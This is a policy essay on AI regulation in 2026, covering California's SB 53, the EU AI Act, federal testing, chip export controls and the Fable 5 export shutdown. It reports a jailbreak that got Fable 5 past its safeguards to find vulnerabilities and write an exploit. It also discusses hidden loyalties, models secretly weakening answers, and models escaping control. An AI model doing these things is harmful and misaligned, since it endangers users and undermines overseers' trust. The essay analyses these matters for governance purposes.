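| Testing | Assess catastrophic risks under the developer's own published framework | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks |
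| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Who sees the results | The public, apart from redactions and reports on internal use | Mainly regulators |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks | Protection for anyone who learns of a breach through work |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

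SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do in response, and how they use outside assessors. This is a clever way to regulate a technology that lawmakers don't understand well, but it encourages companies to write vague frameworks, since they have less to comply with if they promise less.

When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The internal-use summaries are among the few official sources of information about models that no customer has used, but they are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

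Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The European fine could hurt, since a company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion. The Commission gained the power to impose it in August 2026. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release. It works through publicity and by creating evidence for stricter laws.

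Neither law bans open-weight models. SB 53 treats publishing the weights as one way of deploying a model, so a developer that publishes them must provide the same report as one that sells access. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased weights. Someone who downloads a frontier model and retrains it a little is not a frontier developer, because the law counts only the compute that person used.

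The EU exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some paperwork, but they must still respect copyright and summarise the training data. The exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The licence must also be truly open, so Kimi K3, whose licence requires larger sellers to negotiate with Moonshot, probably would not qualify at any size.

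### Federal testing

The US federal government's system for testing AI models is formally voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. The government gets up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware, down from 90 in a draft Trump had abandoned a month earlier. Three agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of one of them, the National Security Agency, decides which models the system covers. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that developers can also share a model early with operators of critical infrastructure to give them time to prepare. The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement.

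Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model for 26 June, but at the government's request it offered only a limited preview to partners whose participation it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, such a request is voluntary in name only. The liberal think tank opposes the administration on most things, but the sequence it describes is hard to interpret any other way.

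CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it private. In mid-October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers or who may read it.

On 29 September six AI companies signed a separate accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

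California has published duties for labs but cannot stop a release, while Washington has stopped releases without publishing its standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a law that would publish its standards and let the government stop releases. He compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks and with protections against political favouritism. Reversing a release would not work on weights that people had already downloaded, so control of open models would depend entirely on the test beforehand.

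### Why compute is the lever

Rules like these need some way to find frontier developers and make them obey. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues gave the fullest argument for using compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and people can move abroad or work in secret. Chips differ in four ways:

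- **Detectable.** The 12,700 accelerators in the example above would draw more than 20 megawatts, and it is hard to hide a building that uses so much electricity.
- **Excludable.** A government can keep a chip from a buyer, but it cannot make people forget a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, which gives an upper limit on the calculations their owner can do.
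- **Made by few firms.** Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines that print them.

By controlling the supply of AI chips, a government can see who is training large models, decide who gets chips, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. This works only because the chip industry is already so concentrated. If a hundred factories in forty countries made good AI chips, no government could control the supply. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could themselves concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

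The federal government has only briefly regulated computing power at home. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold California later adopted. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Compute regulation is also better at finding a secret data centre than at finding a secret use of a known one. A training run at the Californian threshold needs about 1,600 eight-accelerator servers for three months, roughly 1 percent of the servers that Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have rented. Someone counting chips from outside could not tell such a run from ordinary work for customers. Checking what a lab does with its chips requires records from the machines or people inside the building.

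### Keeping chips from an authoritarian state

Export controls are meant to limit a foreign government's power by restricting its access to compute. In October 2022, the US began requiring a licence to sell powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it applies to TSMC. Related controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to produce its own chips.

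To decide which chips are powerful, officials multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each value it works with. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. The main threshold has been 4,800 since 2023. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, which scores 2,368, for the Chinese market.

Under the scaling laws, a shortage of chips delays a developer's progress. If Chinese developers have a tenth as much compute as American ones and both supplies grow fourfold a year, Chinese developers reach any given amount of compute about 1.7 years later, because 4^1.7 is roughly 10. At threefold growth, the delay is 2.1 years. In his June essay, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines.

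The measured delay is much shorter. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Anthropic attributes the short delay largely to distillation and smuggling. The US government has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that scores more than three times the threshold, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

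Distillation does not supply the chips needed to run a model, though. A government with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, so chip controls still limit military and research uses even if the gap between models closes.

Chip controls are a weaker defence for people who live under a repressive government. To win a war, a regime needs better AI than its rivals abroad, but to repress its own citizens it only needs better AI than they have. An older model on a modest number of chips may be enough to read everyone's messages. Chip controls can make that surveillance slower and more expensive, but they cannot remove the regime's advantage over the population.

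### Slowing the frontier

The rules described so far let companies decide how fast to develop AI. Since July 2026, a growing number of people inside those companies have asked for a way to control the pace. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks for the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

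The signatories say that no lab can risk slowing down alone, which is the problem Bostrom saw in a tight race. The labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. An agreement works only if the labs can check on each other and someone can punish those that break it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to do this in September. He had concluded that AI was improving much faster because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

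1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

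Anthropic took the first step alone, and Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

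A law would answer the objection about penalties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined one in November that includes embedded evaluators, audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. By then, Anthropic had started working with its evaluators. Verification would still need money and technology. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal body that tests models, and work on tools for checking compliance, neither of which would rely on the labs' goodwill.

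Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on self-improving AI a priority for the next Congress.

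Amodei thinks a halt to AI development is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the benefits. His own plan has a similar problem, since its third step depends on governments that might promise to slow down and then continue in secret. They could hide the work on the servers of a large cloud company.

### Whether the rules help challengers

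In his August reply to Gavin Baker, Amodei claimed that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the frontier labs and help smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, that the tests he favours are stricter for frontier models, and that pacing would restrain only the very best models while others catch up.

His account of SB 53 is slightly wrong. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, whatever its revenue. Smaller developers must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the $1 million penalties apply only to large developers, so his point is still mostly right.

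The argument about testing depends on how the challenger catches up. Suppose a challenger is four months behind the leader and a mandatory test delays the leader's releases by two months. The leader finishes a model in month 0, and its staff start using it that day.

| | Leader releases | Challenger releases an equal model | Gap the public sees | Leader's internal lead over the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
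| No test | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Test for the leader only | Month 2 | Month 4 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Same, but the challenger distils the leader's model | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Test for both | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months | 4 months |

If the challenger works independently, the public gap halves from four months to two, as Amodei would hope. If it needs to distil the leader's released model, the delay holds up the challenger too, and the leader's internal lead grows. If the challenger has to take the same test, the public gap returns to four months.

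The leader's internal lead does not shrink in any of these cases. The test also gives the leader's staff two months with a model that nobody outside can use. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in two months. That advantage is small for writing a contract but larger for building the next model, especially if progress accelerates.

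So far federal testing has changed little. The government held back GPT-5.6 for 12 days, about a tenth of a four-month gap. Even a delay of the full 30 days would close only a quarter of the gap, and less if the company spent the time on tests it would have run anyway.

Lighter tests for challengers are also hard to reconcile with the purpose of testing. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a better model already exists, and more dangerous if its weights are open, because nobody can withdraw it. A safety advocate could reply that by then evaluators will have studied the leader's model for four months and defenders will have had time to prepare. This reply is stronger for software than for biology, where defences take far longer than four months to put in place.

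Pacing would help challengers more than testing would, because it restrains what a lab does internally. If the leader had to work at half speed while a challenger four months behind continued at full speed, the challenger would catch up in eight months. If work at the frontier stopped completely, it would catch up in four. A challenger that depended on copying the leader would slow down too. The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell whether the leader is obeying.

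### What the rules leave out

Most of these rules deal with accidents and misuse. Neither SB 53 nor the federal tests limit market share or prices. A small provision of SB 53 bears on gatekeeping by requiring developers to publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on the use of a model. That might have forced Anthropic to disclose its policy of secretly giving worse answers to people training rival systems, although a lawyer could argue that a restriction on certain users is not generally applicable.

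The law's definition of catastrophic risk matters most for seizures of power. A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
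- escape the control of its developer or user.

A chief executive who used an obedient AI to take over a government would probably fall outside this definition, because the executive would be supervising the AI and it would not have escaped anyone's control. A hidden loyalty might qualify, since a military robot that secretly obeyed its designer would be evading its user's control. SB 53 is therefore better suited to catching a junior engineer who tampers with a model than to catching the company's leaders.

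The act does even less about the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A president who replaced soldiers with AI under a valid contract would not be creating a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

The EU AI Act does more to restrain governments. It bans social scoring, meaning officials may not rate people's general behaviour and treat them worse for it, and limits police use of live facial recognition in public places. But it does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, which a coup would depend on.

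Amodei recognises both dangers. In January Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he had named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. His June essay has a chapter on the state, with proposals that go well beyond testing:

- Autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders, perhaps with a legal panel holding an off switch.
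- Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home, including for policing.
- Officials could no longer buy people's data in bulk from private companies and analyse it for domestic surveillance.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

The last proposal would use regulation to give people some of what Zuckerberg hopes to achieve by distributing AI widely. The law would guarantee citizens access to a strong model when they needed it, so they would not have to own one. But the guarantee would offer little protection under a ruler who ignored the courts.

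Amodei is less specific about companies. He wants AI developers to have more separation of power than ordinary firms and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example, though insiders can overrule the trust. The embedded evaluators he proposes could check the training process for hidden loyalties. But he describes their job as verifying safety practices and assessing the models, which doesn't obviously include monitoring what executives ask the models to do.

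Whistleblowers might notice that, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to handle the risk of serious incidents. An accountant or an engineer on another team who discovered a plot would have to rely on California's older, more general law. A deeper problem, which Fisher raises in an essay on protecting liberty as governments and companies automate, is that automation removes potential whistleblowers along with the people who might refuse an order. A lab that automates its research would lose these witnesses early.

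## How regulation can itself concentrate power

Regulation restrains AI labs by giving officials power over them and by making models more expensive to build and sell. Both effects can concentrate power. Rules that small companies cannot afford to follow protect large ones, which gives the large companies a reason to ask for more rules. A government that can stop a model's release can also use that power against companies it dislikes, or to get the best models for itself. Regulatory capture by the leading labs is still mostly a prediction. Government control has gone further. In 2026 the Trump administration twice used national security powers against the same AI company.

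### Costs and queues

Suppose a law requires developers to write safety frameworks, run tests, hire auditors and report incidents, and this costs each developer $10 million a year, regardless of size. The figure is invented, but much of the work is the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Same, if companies below $500 million are exempt |
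|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company would probably close. An exemption like California's saves it but does nothing for the middle one, whose burden is still a hundred times heavier than the giant's. Under such an exemption, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million also has to pay $10 million more, so it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival.

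But these percentages exaggerate the effect on anyone trying to reach the frontier. Renting the compute for one training run at California's threshold costs about $110 million, so compliance would add about 9 percent to the cost of that run. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 500 times as much as compliance would. A start-up that can raise billions for chips can also raise $10 million for testers and lawyers. Fixed costs hurt small companies that adapt other firms' models most, but those companies mostly fall below the compute thresholds.

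Waiting for approval may hurt AI developers more than the cost of complying with regulation. Kahn reports David Sacks's prediction that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". If an agency can test 12 models a year and developers submit 20, the backlog grows by eight models a year. After three years, 24 models are waiting, and a developer who joins the end of the queue waits two years. By then, an open-weight model that started four months behind the frontier would be of little use. A large lab could keep selling its older models while it waited, but a start-up with a single product would have no income. Whoever decided which model to test next would have a great deal of power over both.

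The law could set a deadline after which a developer may release a model without approval. Untested models would then be released whenever the agency fell behind, which safety advocates would not accept. Federal officials held back GPT-5.6 for only 12 days, but they have handled very few models so far.

Sacks also argued that testing would handicap the US against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the US on labelling data and AI-generated content.

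### What closed labs stand to gain

Menlo's survey allows a rough estimate of how much the closed labs could gain from rules that burden cheaper rivals. Open-weight models handled 19 percent of businesses' tokens, at less than a fifth of the closed models' average price. If a rule removed the open models and all that work moved to closed ones at current prices, the closed labs' income from these customers would rise by about 23 percent (19 ÷ 81). The real figure would be lower because many buyers would refuse to pay more than five times as much, but the labs could then raise prices for everybody.

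All three measures that Dario Amodei asked for in July would hinder Anthropic's competitors to some degree. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would mainly affect the Chinese developers who make most of the leading open-weight models, and mandatory testing could delay those models or keep them off the American market. But somebody with no shares in Anthropic could want the same three measures for the reasons he gave, so his motive can't be inferred from the measures alone.

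Anthropic's conduct towards AI researchers is better evidence. Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team and sits on Amazon's board, argues in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic used safety as a reason to hinder potential competitors. The company stopped secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to people building AI models, but Fable 5 still openly refused to use its newest abilities to help them. Ng compares this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. Anthropic would say that AI research is dangerous if it leads to AI that improves itself. That view may be sincere, but a lab that holds it and helps write the safety rules could end up making competition with itself a safety violation.

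Amodei's main answer to the charge of regulatory capture is that the rules he supports exempt smaller companies or apply only to the most capable models. He has also compared regulation with the courts. A single judge can take away a company's property, but courts usually make small firms safer from large ones. The comparison holds only if the regulator, like a court, publishes its rules, hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled.

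Kahn prefers to compare AI with restaurants. He repeats a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, and adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He admits that large chains probably find the rules easier to comply with, but argues that the public is better off with food safety laws.

He is right that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are an easy case. They are relatively cheap to open, and if an inspector unfairly closes one, its customers can eat at 3,000 others. With three large suppliers of frontier models, one unfair refusal could remove a third of the suppliers. Amodei's comparison with aircraft is closer but less reassuring, because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Their dominance is probably due mainly to the enormous cost of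 developing an airliner, not to safety certification, and the same may be true of AI.

### Whether exemptions last

An exemption protects challengers only as long as they stay under its thresholds. California's law is little more than a year old, so there has been little time to see how well its exemption works as training runs grow. If the law isn't amended, the exemption would cover fewer companies each year. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 percent of the compute at which the law applies. If its developer's training runs grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending is growing, they would reach the threshold in about two years.

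The revenue test could apply to a successful start-up even sooner. Bloomberg reported in August that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, according to Kahn. A company whose revenue grew sevenfold a year would go from $20 million to $500 million in about 20 months.

Lawmakers can update thresholds, but so far American politicians have abandoned or loosened them. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a rule that would have controlled exports of model weights, and later he let Nvidia sell China a chip well above the old limit. This record gives little support to the fear that exemptions will gradually shrink, but it suggests that a company cannot rely on any threshold surviving the next election. In the government's strongest action against an AI company, officials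 named two models instead of using a threshold.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block requests about hacking. Mythos went only to selected partners, who use it to find software flaws before attackers do. The same day, a researcher at Britain's AISI wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak, a way of getting harmful answers past the safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Amazon's researchers also found a jailbreak, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

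According to Sacks, the White House asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and he refused. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, reports that a script he ran to send the model a greeting about once a minute stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm.

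The order did not mention American customers, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check anybody's nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model indirectly, through an office program that sends it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that a company might break the rules if its software let a foreign colleague use the model. The note also calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

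#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially and immediately requires a single company to get a licence to export something. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreigners, including those from close allies.

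It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as exporting it. Under American law, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who asks Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights, and in 2016 the Commerce Department took the position that potential access alone is not a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

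The government could reply that a foreign lab could distil the model from enough of its answers, so access might amount to a slow release. It could also reply that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. But the second argument justifies blocking those particular answers, and a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Fable's filters did not work.

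#### What the jailbreak showed

The two sides disagreed about this. Sacks called the flaw grave and said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

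If that is accurate, attackers could easily get elsewhere anything the order took from them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and the government did not publish its own evidence. The AI Village, a group of security researchers that has organised public tests of AI safeguards, sided with the company in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*. It argued that no model can resist every jailbreak, so a consistent regulator would have to ban every model, and that the shutdown took a valuable tool from people who maintain free software, many of them not American.

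The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Neither fact proves that officials acted out of spite, but a regulator with published standards could have cited them to answer that suspicion.

#### Reaction abroad and restoration

The shutdown alarmed America's allies more than its rivals. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and two leading French politicians, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, urged Europeans to back domestic firms such as Mistral. The British government later began to assess what losing American frontier models would cost the country, according to the Financial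 Times. Ng expects more moves toward domestic suppliers, because China's chipmaking advanced slowly for decades and sped up once the US restricted its supply.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos or Fable, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July.

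Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter to Fable that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for government research. It had already been doing some pre-release testing with the government for nearly two years.

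Congress passed no legislation in those 18 days. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw its model, lost its best products for over two weeks while preparing to sell shares to the public, and then offered officials a larger role in its future releases.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had clashed with Anthropic a few months earlier over how the military could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that came to allow offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told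 Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

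Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even outside defence. Taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic and Amazon from renting it servers. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. The same day, a senior defence official emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here."

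#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for the company on almost every point. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The department could still buy its AI from another supplier.

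On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would fail at tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

This is the danger of hidden loyalties from the buyer's side. A military that depends on a model cannot easily tell what its developer has trained it to refuse. In its response to Judge Lin's ruling, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the related argument that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026). But the same fear applies to every AI supplier, and Anthropic stood out only because it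 had objected openly. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

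The dispute bears directly on the danger of an army that never refuses orders. Anthropic declined to provide AI for two of the uses that would most help a would-be dictator, and the government tried to cut it off from much of its business. Hegseth's objection that "unelected tech executives" should not hold a veto over the armed forces was a serious one, because a company that can decide how an army fights is also a concentration of power. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, and the department had other suppliers that set no such conditions.

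### Who holds the off-switch

Commerce's June order worked quickly because one company held the weights. The developer of a closed model is easy to find and can cut off every customer at once, so a government can withdraw the model without searching users' computers.

Officials cannot remotely shut off weights that people have already downloaded. To withdraw Kimi K3, they could order American hosts to stop offering it and Hugging Face to delete its copy. Most people use K3 through a host, so many would quickly lose access. But anyone who kept a copy could still run it on their own machines or on a rented server abroad. Open weights therefore give the most protection to people who own the hardware to run them.

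Control of a model depends on who holds its weights, whether or not the developer has published them. According to Judge Lin's order, once Claude is installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Unlike the Pentagon, British hospitals had no copy that was protected from a shutdown by the supplier.

In his March conversation with Interconnects, Dean Ball called open weights an "insurance policy" against governments. He said foreign officials already feared an American president would get angry with a country such as Brazil and turn off public services that relied on American models. He thought the Pentagon's campaign would make some American companies equally nervous, because a government can regulate any commercial relationship. But he expected open models to struggle over the next five years.

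Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to have a reliable off-switch. In arguing for it, Lieu cited the White House's restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the attack on Hugging Face. The switch would be valuable if a model started attacking computers by itself. But a president could also order a company to use it, so the bill would need to state who may give the order and on what evidence.

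### Classified testing

Governments have a good reason to keep some tests secret, since a public test of hacking ability would show attackers what to practise and let developers train their models to pass. Ball has warned, however, that classified testing could give intelligence agencies a monopoly. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the federal system covers, and the agency also breaks into foreign computers. Up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown flaws would therefore be useful to it. The NSA could report the flaws to the companies affected or keep them for its own operations.

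Longer delays in releasing models would concentrate power further. If officials judged a model too dangerous to release, the developer and the agencies would still have it, and nobody else could check whether the danger was real. A few such decisions in a row could leave the intelligence services with AI several months ahead of anything a court, a newspaper or an opposition party could use. This could happen without anyone in the agencies planning it, because each decision to hold back a model could be reasonable in itself.

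There is little sign of such a monopoly so far. Mythos also went to private companies, and GPT-5.6 soon reached the public. But the framework is secret, so outsiders could not easily tell if this began to change.

### Restraining the regulator

Four safeguards would help to provide the protection against political favouritism that Amodei asked for in June, and each exists only in part.

One safeguard is to publish the criteria. California's thresholds and duties are in its statute, whereas the administration keeps its testing framework private and did not explain its security concern in the June letter. Officials could publish the passing mark and the procedure while keeping the questions secret, as schools do with exams. Anthropic is drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their scale would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how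 many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. The scale is sensible, but four of the largest companies in the industry are writing it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from a newsletter Ng's company publishes, also warns that government review could end with only a few models getting through.

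Courts already provide some protection. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic within about a month and made that permanent in August, but the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Export controls are harder to challenge, because Congress exempted them from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies' decisions. One company sued over Fable on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A lab whose newest model may be out of date in six months will usually prefer a quick deal to winning a long lawsuit, so judicial review needs deadlines to be of much use.

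Independent testers would make it harder for officials to invent a danger and for labs to hide one. CAISI examined Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The original warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and sells its own AI models. Anthropic's new embedded evaluators are outsiders, but the company invited them. None of these testers is independent of both the government and the industry.

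The last safeguard is to separate the tester from the customer, and the federal system does worst on this one. The NSA began using Mythos in April, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, and two months later its director gained the power to decide which models the government tests. The agency is also part of the Department of War, which was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. An official in that position may be fair, but a lab negotiating a military contract still has to consider how a refusal might affect its next release.

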